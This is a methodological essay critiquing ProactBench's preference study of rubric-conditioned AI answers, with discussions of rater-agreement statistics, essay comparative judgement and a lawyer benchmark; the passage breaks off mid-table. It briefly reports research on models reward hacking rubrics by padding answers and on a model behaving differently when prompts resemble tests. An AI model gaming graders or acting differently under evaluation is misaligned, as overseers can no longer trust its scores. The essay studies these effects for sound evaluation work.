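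The study also included no real users. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings both from people who had taken part in a conversation and from outsiders told to judge as if they had, because outsiders' ratings might not reflect what users prefer. ProactBench's raters were all outsiders. They stood in for a user played by a language model, which had no real task to complete, and they were paid to read the responses, so unrequested advice was little bother to them.

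### Answer lengths and rubric scores

Harfi and colleagues report no lengths for either kind of answer and did not control for length. They indicate length only in passing, when they describe the pairs as "two paragraph-length responses". The six data files listed in the paper hold task designs, audit decisions and finished dialogues. Anyone could measure the length of the ordinary answers from the dialogues, but the paper lists no file of rubric-conditioned answers to compare them with.

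The rubric-conditioned answers are likely to be longer, because a model passes a RECOVERY trigger by adding something and the rubric doesn't penalize it for adding too much. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues more generally that a longer response has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied models trained on medical and science rubrics. The models improved mostly on criteria that reward the presence of some content, and those criteria were associated with longer answers containing more claims. Many of the ordinary answers in ProactBench were also probably short, since Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed with a sign-off or a curt acknowledgement.

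Rubrics can also make answers shorter. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), which used rubrics to train a model on health questions, the average answer shrank from 683 tokens (word fragments) to 364. The hatchback example shows that a proactive answer need not be long. As printed, GPT-5.5's passing checklist has 52 words and Qwen's failing farewell has 53. A shorter version in the paper's introduction compares an 11-word farewell with 23 words of advice on what order to pack the car in. Without the lengths of the answers in the 80 pairs, readers can't tell which of these cases the pairs resemble.

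Even if the rubric-conditioned answers were longer, the raters may have disliked the extra length. The 79.9% would then understate how much they liked the content.

The study also lacks rubric scores for the new answers. Harfi and colleagues write that they "define" the rubric-conditioned answers as proactive, which treats seeing the rubric as equivalent to satisfying it. A model can fail to follow an instruction or follow it clumsily, and scoring the 191 new answers with GPT-5.4 would have shown how often that happened. Without those scores, the study compares two ways of prompting a model rather than high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. If a tenth of the rubric-conditioned answers failed their own rubrics but won anyway, those wins would still count as evidence for the rubrics.

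Work on training suggests that rubric scores and preferences may not move together. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), models trained to cover as many rubric criteria as possible gave more complete answers but won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model on one set of medical prompts. When the researchers changed the reward to also require that each part of an answer be necessary and correct, rubric coverage stayed about the same but the win rate rose to 68.0%. Rubric coverage therefore did not measure most of what decided those comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar split among model judges. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original, which was more concise and accurate.

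### Ordinary answers that had already passed

An ordinary answer that passes already has the top grade, so the rubric-conditioned answer can at best equal it. A rater who voted strictly by the rubric's grades would call these pairs ties or, if forced to choose, pick at random. The rubric-conditioned answers still won 70.3% of these comparisons.

Some of that excess could come from grading mistakes. When people marked 18 answers that GPT-5.4 had passed, the majority gave three of them only a partial pass. If a sixth of the passes in the preference study were also really partial, and the new answers won 85% of those pairs, as they did for other partial passes, and half of the rest, their win rate would be 56%, which is at the bottom of the interval for this group.

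The rubric-conditioned answers might also have been more proactive within the range that counts as a pass, since one good suggestion earns the same grade as three. If so, the votes measured proactivity more finely than the rubric did, which would support the votes as a measure but not the three-point scale. Or raters might have responded to something the rubric doesn't mention, such as length, organization or general effort. Harfi and colleagues describe the result as "a quality lift across the distribution", which fits any of these explanations.

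The choice model gives a rough estimate of how much of the preference for rubric-conditioned answers may come from advantages other than the grade. The log-odds of choosing the rubric-conditioned answer are 1.55 where the ordinary answer had failed and 0.86 where it had passed. If every rubric-conditioned answer passed and its other advantages were equally large in both groups, those advantages would be worth 0.86, more than half of the 1.55. Moving from a fail to a pass would be worth the remaining 0.69, which alone would give a win rate of 67%.

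The estimate is uncertain. The group that had passed has only 37 comparisons, and its interval runs from 0.24 to 1.57, so the other advantages could account for anywhere from about a sixth of the effect to all of it. The assumption of equal advantages is also doubtful, because an ordinary answer that passed already contains a suggestion and is probably longer than a farewell. If so, any length advantage the new answer had would be smaller against it, and part of the 0.69 would be an effect of length.

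### What else the instructions changed

Only the rubric-conditioned answers came from a prompt with extra instructions, so any benefit that extra instructions of any kind would bring counts in the rubric's favour. Harfi and colleagues acknowledge one version of this problem. A rubric directs the model towards a behaviour, but it also signals that a judge will score the answer, and their design can't separate the two effects.

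That signal can change how a model writes. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in prompts that resembled either a test or ordinary use. The test-like prompts lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters or more, with little consistent gain in accuracy. In code-fixing tasks, these prompts improved the formatting of the answer but not the fix. The evidence is suggestive at most, since it comes from one small model and some of the prompts included explicit instructions to show its work.

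Encouragement alone can also affect preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts that called the model "world-class" at a task with prompts that called it "skilled". The "world-class" outputs won 61.2% of comparisons overall and 74.4% for essays, although the prompt didn't describe what a good answer contains. In log-odds, 61.2% is about a third of ProactBench's 79.9%. This shows that such a cue can have a large enough effect to matter, but the tasks and judges were too different to estimate how much of ProactBench's result came from encouragement. ProactBench could have measured the effect directly with a third condition in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was told only that someone would grade its answer.

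The rubric may also have given the model too much help. Harfi and colleagues argue that it introduces no new facts, since the model already has the whole conversation. They conclude that Gemini's poor ordinary answers reflect a default behaviour, not a limit on its ability. But RECOVERY has no general rubric; each trigger has its own, which can show the model which fact matters. In the hatchback dialogue, the rubric is based on the principle that loading the car justifies a packing list. Noticing that connection is the ability ProactBench is meant to test. GPT-5.4, the Planner that wrote the rubric, also knew the user's background and hidden goal.

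Raters may therefore have liked GPT-5.4's idea of a useful next step, as carried out by Gemini. That would still be evidence that the rubrics describe things people like, but weaker evidence that Gemini could be proactive without a hint, or that raters favor proactivity in general and not just these particular suggestions.

The paper's remaining caveats concern scope. The researchers sampled each kind of answer once and tested one model on one type of trigger. They have committed to repeating the study with at least three more models and with CRITICAL triggers before generalizing. All the simulated users are American, and norms about unsolicited advice vary between cultures. Harfi and colleagues also warn that a high RECOVERY score should not be a universal training target, because initiative can be intrusive.

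They nevertheless propose using the two kinds of answer as training pairs, with "the human-preferred direction known by construction". *EvoLM* (2026), a method in which a model and its rubrics improve together, did this in side experiments, labelling the answer written with the rubric as preferred without asking anyone. ProactBench's raters disagreed with this labelling rule in 20% of comparisons, and in 30% of those where the ordinary answer had already passed. A reward model trained on such pairs would also learn any regular difference between the two kinds of answer, including those that no rater cared about.

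## What it shows when raters agree in one direction

Harfi and colleagues also report how raters agreed on the 25 pairs in their preference study that had at least three raters each. Most raters chose the rubric-conditioned answer in 23 of these pairs, and all of them chose it in four. In no pair did every rater choose the ordinary answer. Harfi and colleagues write that "when raters converge, they converge on B", their label for the rubric-conditioned answer.

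A high win rate produces agreement in one direction by itself, even among raters who ignore what the answers say, so this agreement isn't separate evidence for the 79.9% win rate.

### What an 80% win rate already predicts

Suppose each rater rolls a ten-sided die for every pair and chooses A on a 9 or a 10 and B on anything else. With three raters per pair, all three choose B in 0.8³, or 51.2%, of pairs. Exactly two choose it in another 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. B therefore has a majority in 89.6% of pairs, an average of 22.4 out of 25. All three raters choose A in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of pairs, an average of 0.2 out of 25.

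Harfi and colleagues don't compare their counts of 23 and zero with what chance would produce given the win rate. The counts are about what chance would produce, so they add little to the win rate.

If raters could always tell which answer was better, and B were better in 20 of the 25 pairs and A in the other five, B's win rate would again be 80%, but all the raters would agree on every pair.

| Votes from three raters | Pairs expected from dice | Pairs expected from perfect judges |
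|---|---|---|
| Three for B | 12.8 | 20 |
| Two for B, one for A | 9.6 | 0 |
| One for B, two for A | 2.4 | 0 |
| Three for A | 0.2 | 5 |

The last row shows most clearly how perfect judges would differ from raters who generally lean towards B. If raters had agreed on A in some pairs and on B in others, that would be evidence that they were responding to the particular answers in each pair. No pair got a unanimous vote for A, which weakens the evidence as much as it strengthens it. B may have been better in every pair, or raters may have liked something all the B answers had in common.

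ProactBench had four unanimous votes for B, which is also fewer than the dice would produce. Its 25 pairs received between 106 and 126 of the study's 146 ratings, so each pair had an average of four or five raters rather than three. The dice would produce about ten unanimous votes for B with four raters per pair and about eight with five.

One rater may account for much of the shortfall in unanimous votes. Six of the eight raters chose B in 80% to 100% of their comparisons, averaging about 92%. The rater who left early split six votes evenly. The rater who spent a median of 20 seconds per pair chose B four times in 20. If four raters each independently choose B 90% of the time, they all choose it in 66% of pairs. Adding a fifth who chooses it 20% of the time reduces that to 13%. If all 20 of the quick rater's pairs were among the 25, the expected number of unanimous votes for B would be about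 six, not far from the four observed. A single dissenter rarely overturns a majority among five, which helps explain why the study had 23 majorities but only four unanimous votes.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Statisticians have several ways to separate agreement about particular items from agreement that raters' overall leanings would produce anyway. As Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the best-known coefficients compare observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

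(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the share of items on which two raters agree, and Ae is the share on which they would agree by chance. The numerator is how much the raters improved on chance, and the denominator is the most they could have improved on it.

Ae in Cohen's kappa depends on how often each rater chooses A and B. If one rater chooses B 80% of the time and another chooses it 70% of the time, they would both choose B by chance in 56% of pairs and both choose A in 6%, so Ae is 0.62. If they agree on 81% of pairs, kappa is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.5.

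Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is how often two raters of the same item disagree, and De is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would disagree. Alpha can handle missing ratings and count some disagreements as worse than others. In Klaus Krippendorff's guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2011), an alpha of zero means that observers can't distinguish among the items, or that they assign values at random in the pool's overall proportions. The dice raters fit the second description, so their alpha would be about zero even though B would have a majority in 22 of 25 pairs.

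The difference between kappa and alpha matters when raters have opposite leanings. Alpha treats a consistent difference between raters as disagreement, while kappa allows for some of it when calculating chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two stock analysts, one who usually recommends buying and one who usually recommends selling. They agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, so their advice is less reproducible, but an investor has more reason to trust them when they do agree. ProactBench's one contrary rater cast only four votes for B, but by the same reasoning, each is better evidence for the particular answer chosen than another vote from someone who nearly always chooses B.

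Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), Gwet assumes that raters guess only some of the time. Two raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and they then agree half the time. Nobody can observe who guessed, so Gwet estimates the probability from how evenly the ratings divide. If p is the average share of ratings for B, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at an even split and 0.19 when 95% of ratings go to B. Half of that gives the chance agreement:

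Ae = 2p(1 − p)

Harfi and colleagues report alpha for the study in which people applied the rubric but no such coefficient for the preference study, though their counts allow a rough calculation. If all 25 pairs had five raters and each of the 21 split votes had one dissenter, the smallest disagreement possible, two raters of the same split pair would agree 60% of the time. Including the four unanimous pairs raises the average to 66%. Raters who choose B 80% of the time would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so alpha would be about zero even in this favourable case. Uneven numbers of raters and the two tied ratings could raise it, but only to about 0.15.

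When people marked single answers with the RECOVERY rubric, alpha was 0.69. Harfi and colleagues call this agreement substantial, although Artstein and Poesio note a stricter convention in which values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Still, 0.69 is far above the highest alpha the preference votes could have reached.

That contrast does not show that the preference raters were careless. For the marking study, Harfi and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of answers that GPT-5.4 had passed, partly passed and failed, so raters had plenty of differences to agree on. In the preference study, B was supposed to be better in every pair, so raters had almost no chance of reaching a high alpha, however carefully they read.

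### Ninety percent agreement and a kappa below zero

For example, two raters might each judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose B in 90 pairs, only the first chooses B in five, and only the second chooses B in the other five, so they never both choose A.

The raters agree on 90% of pairs. Each chooses B 95 times, so they would agree by chance 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or −0.05, which is slightly below chance, and alpha is also about −0.05. For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, so the result is (0.90 − 0.095)/0.905, or 0.89, which looks excellent.

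| Votes on 100 pairs | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 both B, 10 split, none both A | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 45 both B, 10 split, 45 both A | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dice that choose B 95% of the time | 90.5% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 80 both B, 20 split, none both A | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Gwet gives a similar example, in which two raters agree on 94% of 125 people but Scott's pi, which is closely related to alpha, is −0.03. He finds this counterintuitive and thinks pi and kappa overestimate chance agreement when nearly everything falls into one category, because they are calculated as if every rating could have been a guess.

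Artstein and Poesio think the low values are justified because reliability requires raters to tell categories apart. When one category is very common, raters can agree often without doing this, so the test is whether they agree on the rare category. When raters seldom disagree and choose each category at similar rates, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare choices that the other also makes. In the example, each rater chose A five times, but the two never chose it for the same pair, so that share is zero.

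Krippendorff's *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* argues that ratings that vary little contain little information about reliability. On this view, a kappa of −0.05 doesn't establish that the two raters are unreliable, because they may be excellent judges who were given items that barely differed.

In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (2023), Vach and Gerke show that the quantity AC1 subtracts as chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent raters who each choose B with probability p will *disagree*. At a given level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the votes become more lopsided. Two raters who choose at random, independently of each other, and pick B 95% of the time get an AC1 of 0.90.

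Vach and Gerke also show that AC1 can be high even when raters agree as little as possible given how often each chooses A. Their example is in the last row of the table. The first row also shows this. Each rater there chooses A five times, so they can disagree on at most ten pairs. They do disagree on ten, and AC1 is still 0.89.

Gwet's reasoning is especially hard to apply to preferences because Gwet assumes that any rating that isn't a guess is correct. That may be reasonable for a diagnosis with a definite answer. But a person who always picks the longer reply never guesses, and a study of a rubric needs to establish whether those choices are correct.

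Kappa and alpha are therefore better suited to testing whether raters can distinguish pairs where B is better from pairs where A is better. Even then, a value near zero can occur when most votes are right. If B really were better in all 100 pairs and each rater independently made a mistake in 5% of them, agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would be zero, even though 95% of the votes were right. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each category. In the first row of the table, 180 of the 190 votes for B had a matching vote from the other rater, and none of the ten votes for A did. Readers can see from those two figures that all of the agreement was on B, which they can't see from −0.05 or 0.89.

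### Agreement based on length

Correcting for chance doesn't remove a shared bias. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, where A is longer in half the pairs and B is longer in the other half. If both raters always choose the longer answer, they agree on every pair, and kappa, alpha and AC1 all equal 1 even though the raters judged only length. As Artstein and Poesio observe, two people who witness the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

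A tutorial by Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a more realistic case with simulated ratings of 120 requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three human raters and three language models score each request from 0 to 5. The models use four versions of the same rubric and score everything five times. Kishore built a preference for longer requests into the models' scores but not the human ones.

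The usual checks did not reveal the bias. Across the five repeated runs of each model and rubric version, alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94. The models' average score correlated with the average human score at 0.88, and the two averages were almost identical overall. Kishore found the bias only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. It grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length (about 9.5 words).

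A bias that raters share can make scores look more reliable. Reliability statistics treat consistent differences between answers as signal and inconsistent ones as error. If every rater gives longer answers extra credit, the differences between answers become larger and more consistent. In Kishore's simulation, the variance that counted as signal was 1.09 for the models and 0.87 for the humans, and part of the models' figure came from length.

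Kishore introduced the bias deliberately, so the example shows that agreement checks can miss it, but not how often they do. Detecting it also required human scores free of the bias. In a preference study, the human choices are in doubt, so there may be nothing independent to compare them with.

### Valid judgments without agreement

In her 1994 article "Can there be validity without reliability?", the educational researcher Pamela Moss challenged the assumption that agreement is necessary for validity, even if it isn't sufficient. Conventional testing requires independent readers to reach similar scores. Moss contrasted this with how a university committee hires a lecturer. Its members read the whole application, bring different expertise to it and often disagree at first. They then argue from the evidence until they reach a decision they can defend. The initial disagreement is useful because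 it reveals things a single reader would have missed.

In his reply, *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, Mislevy (1994) accepted part of this. He wrote that validity is possible without reliability if reliability means a correlation between raters or a similar index, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw.

Raters can prefer different responses even when each is judging a real quality accurately. Suppose one lawyer prefers the first of two memos because it identifies the main risk, and another prefers the second because a client could act on it. If many of their choices differed like this, kappa would be low, but a researcher who discarded their votes as noise would lose information about what makes a memo good.

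Moss's argument would give little support to votes like ProactBench's, though. Her committee members know the context, see all the evidence and have to persuade one another. Crowd workers judge a stranger's conversation alone and never hear an objection, so nothing in their process replaces the assurance that agreement would otherwise give. To set low agreement aside on Moss's grounds, a researcher would have to justify the votes by the raters' reasons, and someone would have to examine those reasons.

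### Counting raters instead of comparisons

ProactBench's main statistical test treats the 144 non-tied comparisons as independent. If raters had chosen by tossing a coin, a result at least as lopsided as 115 to 29 would have a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. This rules out coin tossing, but such a small probability greatly exaggerates how much the study reveals about people in general, because one rater's 20 votes all reflect the same person's taste. If that person likes long answers or dislikes unrequested advice, the preference will affect all 20.

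In *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008), Gwet notes that raters, like items, are a sample from a larger population, but that the usual uncertainty estimates for agreement coefficients account only for the choice of items.

A simple alternative is to give each rater one vote. Of ProactBench's eight raters, six chose B more often than A, one chose A more often, and one was evenly split. A two-sided sign test leaves out the split rater. If the other seven were each equally likely to lean either way, they would divide six to one or more unevenly with probability 2 × (7 + 1)/128 = 0.125, so the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

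The sign test is deliberately crude. It counts a rater who chose B every time the same as one who chose it 80% of the time, and with seven raters only a unanimous result can reach significance. The eight individual win rates keep more of the information. They average about 77%, and a rough 95% interval based on the differences between raters runs from about 54% to 100%. Harfi and colleagues report a much narrower interval, 74.1% to 85.5%.

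The sign test result depends heavily on the one contrary rater. Without that person, all six raters with a leaning favour B, and the probability falls to 0.031. Rechecking the result without anyone who worked that quickly is a sound precaution, but this rater probably wasn't clicking at random. Random clicking would produce at least 16 votes for A in 20 only 0.6% of the time. Always clicking the answer on the left wouldn't explain the votes either, since the order was random. The rater seems to have noticed some difference between the two kinds of answer and preferred the ordinary kind. Someone in a hurry who picked whichever answer was shorter could have voted this way, as could someone who found the extra advice tiresome, but only the second person would be judging proactivity.

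The eight raters were also fairly similar. Harfi and colleagues recruited people in the United States, Britain and Canada who spoke English as a first language, had at least an undergraduate degree and had qualified on Prolific for AI tasks. People who regularly rate AI answers for money may have formed similar ideas of what makes a good one. A different group, such as people using an answer while they pack a car, might not share those ideas.

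The votes establish that these raters leaned towards the rubric-conditioned answers on average, and that most of them leaned the same way. An 80% win rate could come from a group in which everybody chooses B 80% of the time, or from one in which four-fifths always choose B and one-fifth always choose A. The counts of majorities and unanimous votes can't reliably distinguish the two, but the raters' individual rates can, and they show no sizeable opposing group among these eight people. They are much weaker evidence about everyone else. With one opposing rater in a random sample of eight, the 95% interval for the share of such raters in the population runs from less than 1% to just over half.

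## The same assessors using rubrics and comparisons

In ProactBench, one group compared answers without seeing the rubric, and a separate group used the rubric. If their judgments differ, the cause could be the method or the people. Researchers can rule out the people as the cause by giving both methods to the same assessors, or to assessors from one pool. Education researchers have done this with school essays for years, and Yang and colleagues have done it with lawyers.

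### Comparing essays instead of marking them

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn choices between pairs into positions on a scale. He assumed that a person's impression of an object varies from moment to moment, so the order of two objects of similar quality sometimes reverses. The more consistently people choose A over B, the farther apart the two must be on the scale. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same idea with a slightly different curve.

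Education researchers call this method comparative judgement. Alastair Pollitt, a British researcher on examinations, proposed in 2004 that examiners use it instead of marking. In *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012), he presents it as a return to older practice. Marking is little more than two centuries old, and he assumes that examiners before then judged each piece of work as a whole.

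Pollitt objects to mark schemes because adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to favour reliability at the expense of validity. Yet Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported very high reliability for comparisons too. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays, and the resulting order had a reliability of 0.97. In this research, reliability usually means the share of the variation in essay scores that comes from consistent differences between essays rather than from error.

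The reliability of 0.97 is probably too high, because the software was adaptive, meaning it used earlier results to decide which essays to pair next. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), examined two sets of comparisons of the same 150 English essays. The adaptive set had a reported reliability of 0.97 and the set with random pairs had 0.72, but the scores from random pairs correlated better with the pupils' results on other English assessments. If the adaptive scores had contained so much less error, they should have predicted those results better.

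Comparisons can produce reliable scores without adaptive pairing, but it takes many of them. Across 49 comparative judgement assessments, a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37.

Studies of comparisons and rubrics have mostly found that the two produce similar results. In *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, Steedle and Ferrara (2016) found that comparison scores agreed with rubric scores about as well as two professional scorers would be expected to agree. The comparison scores also correlated slightly better with a multiple-choice writing test. A comparison took 94 seconds on average and a rubric score took 119, but each essay had to appear in about nine comparisons for reliability to exceed 0.80. Since each comparison covers two essays, that is about seven minutes per essay, or the time needed for three or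 four rubric scores.

Sims, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment*, had novice and experienced raters judge essays by English learners both with a rubric and by comparison. After a statistical model corrected for each rater's strictness, the rubric scores had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for the comparisons. The rubric scores correlated at 0.95 with scores that earlier raters had given the essays, and the comparison scores correlated at 0.93. The two methods would have ranked the essays in much the same order.

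### Better judgments or more of them

Unlike ordinary marking, comparisons usually have several people judge each essay and a statistical model combine their judgments. Benton and Gallacher tested whether these two advantages, rather than the act of comparing, explain the good results of comparisons.

The researchers had marks for the 150 essays from 17 examiners, and comparisons of random pairs of those essays from 16 other examiners. For each pair that an examiner in the second group had compared, they looked up the marks that one examiner in the first group had given the same two essays. They treated the essay with the higher mark as the winner and broke ties at random. This gave them a complete set of artificial comparisons from examiners who had only marked the essays.

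The artificial comparisons predicted pupils' other English results about as well as the real comparisons did. Benton and Gallacher conclude that putting two essays side by side doesn't improve the judgment itself. The real comparisons took about as much examiner time as marking every essay three times, but they predicted those results only about as well as marking every essay twice.

The two methods also seem to have measured much the same thing. Scores from the real comparisons correlated at 0.80 with the average mark from the 17 examiners. The comparisons had a reliability of 0.72, so even a perfect measure of the same quality would be expected to correlate with them at only 0.85, the square root of 0.72.

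Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, repeated the test of rubrics against comparisons, this time using a simpler rubric. The essays came from exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Examiners ordinarily choose a level for each of two broad skills, then a precise mark within that level. The simpler rubric used only the levels. Fifteen examiners compared pairs of essays, and ten of them also used the simpler rubric. The instructions for the comparisons included the phrase "gut reaction/instinct is fine".

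| Method | Judgments per essay | Examiner hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with another essay by the same pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Short rubric | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The short rubric did best for a given amount of time. Ten comparisons per essay matched the predictive value of three short-rubric scores but took nearly twice as long. Walland and Benton used a different set of essays for each method so that nobody worked faster by recognizing an essay. The differences in predictive value between the short rubric and the comparisons were not statistically significant, and the reliability figures come from different formulas. The study therefore supports the comparison of time more strongly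 than any claim that one method measures writing better.

### What sways essay judges

Agreement between rubric scores and comparison scores doesn't show what the assessors looked for. In *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work*, van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2022) describe an essay's score from comparisons as reflecting the assessors' consensus. That consensus is an appealing definition of quality if the assessors agree for good reasons.

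When eight judges thought aloud while comparing texts by learners of English, most of them worked much as they would when using a rating scale, and the criteria they considered were relevant to writing. This helps explain why the two methods often agree, since experienced markers may have internalized a rubric and apply it even when they aren't given one. In related research, however, assessors reported considering a broader range of writing features when rating than when comparing, so some may have compared texts on only part of what the rating scale covered.

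Benton and Gallacher found no sign that comparisons favoured long essays more than marking did, as they might if judges used length as a shortcut. Under both methods, very short essays scored poorly, but very long ones did no better than those of average length. All the judges who made the comparisons were experienced markers of that exam, which may explain the similarity.

In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) analysed a large set of ratings by highly trained raters and found that text length also affected scores, beyond the effect of the writer's language proficiency. Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias or whether writing at length is part of writing well. Either way, the 0.93 correlation above could arise partly because rubric scores and preferences both depend on length.

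### Lawyers judging answers of three intended qualities

JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues' study of practising lawyers, gave a very different result from the essay research. The lawyers' comparisons put the answers in the intended order far more often than their rubric scores did.

Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, 11 from two large American law firms and 40 through the data company Snorkel AI. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, supplied 30 tasks. In one, the lawyer's client needs a more favourable indemnification clause, and in another, a company's general counsel needs a memo on how a merger will treat employees' shares. Each task had a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria.

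The researchers needed answers whose relative quality they knew in advance, so they instructed Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write at one of three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions applied the level to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

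For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so every lawyer who did more than one task used both methods, but never on the same task. In an abstract from May 2026, Yang and colleagues wrote that the two kinds of judgment came from "the same experts on the same items". In the November version, they refer more accurately to one pool of experts and the same tasks.

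The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% | 12.7 points (6.7 to 18.6) |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes | |

For rubrics, the win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level answer got the higher score, with equal scores counted as half a win. Language models given the same two tasks showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, matched the intended order 89.0% of the time in comparisons but only 46.5% of the time with rubrics.

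### Why one gap looks so much larger

In the second row of the table, a lawyer's individual choice matched the intended order only about two times in three. The first row suggests that comparisons nearly always work and rubrics hardly work at all, but it reports a rank correlation calculated after pooling the same judgments.

To calculate it, Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgments on a task into a single order of the three levels, then compared that order with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation. With three levels and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. It is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is completely reversed.

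Pooling turns a modest lean into a nearly certain result. Each pair of levels received about 17 votes per task. If each vote independently has a 66.9% chance of going to the higher level, that level will win a majority of the 17 votes about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance per vote, it will win a majority only about 64% of the time. A gap of 13 percentage points between single votes has grown to one of 29 points. (The researchers averaged rubric scores instead of counting votes, so this is only an illustration for the rubrics.)

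The choices of lawyers with no more than three years' experience matched the intended order 74.6% of the time, compared with 66.9% for all lawyers. But their pooled choices had a rank correlation of only 0.571, compared with 0.908 for the full group, because there were too few of them to average out their mistakes.

Adding more lawyers would bring the rank correlation for comparisons closer to 1, even if no individual lawyer judged any better. Averaging more rubric scores might not raise the correlation for rubrics, because the average would converge on the order the criteria imply, which may differ from the intended order.

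The win rate is the better guide to what an individual preference measures, but it can understate the difference between methods because chance alone gives 50%. Comparisons beat chance by 16.9 points, about four times the 4.2-point margin for rubrics.

Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task picked the same level 55.3% of the time. If every lawyer had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level in every comparison, they would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). The votes therefore give no sign that the difference in quality was clearer on some tasks than on others. The low agreement doesn't show that the lawyers were careless, since they usually read different versions of the answers.

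### The better answer was nearly always longer

In 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, the higher-level answer was longer, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

The lawyers chose the shorter answer about a third of the time, so length alone clearly didn't decide their choices. They also didn't choose the longer answer more often when the difference was large. The longer answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in length, 70.7% in the next-to-largest quarter and 65.7% in the largest. Length may not have mattered much to them, or they may have noticed which answer was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

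Yang and colleagues also tried to predict the lawyers' choices from surface features alone: word count, two readability measures, sentence and word length, and the numbers of headings and list items. They trained the predictor on some tasks and tested it on others, where its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.67. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one, so guessing would give 0.5. Knowing which answer came from the higher level would have predicted choices about as well. But the longer answer was nearly always the one from the higher level, so this result doesn't show whether lawyers responded to the features or to the quality that came with them.

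GPT-5.4-mini's choices were easier to predict from the same features (AUC 0.75), while GPT-5.4's were harder (0.57). Two judges can therefore match the intended order at similar rates while relying on appearance to different degrees. GPT-5.4-mini matched the order in 70.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 59.9%, so the model that did better on the benchmark also made choices that looked more superficial.

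### Reversing the length

To separate length from the other differences, the researchers invited back lawyers who had already judged some of the pairs. They kept each excellent answer and replaced its rival with a new one at the same lower level, which was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the original rival had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and its original rival had 1,000, the new rival would have about 3,000.

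Twelve lawyers judged 300 of these pairs.

| Pair | Judgments | Excellent answer's win rate when longer | Its win rate when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
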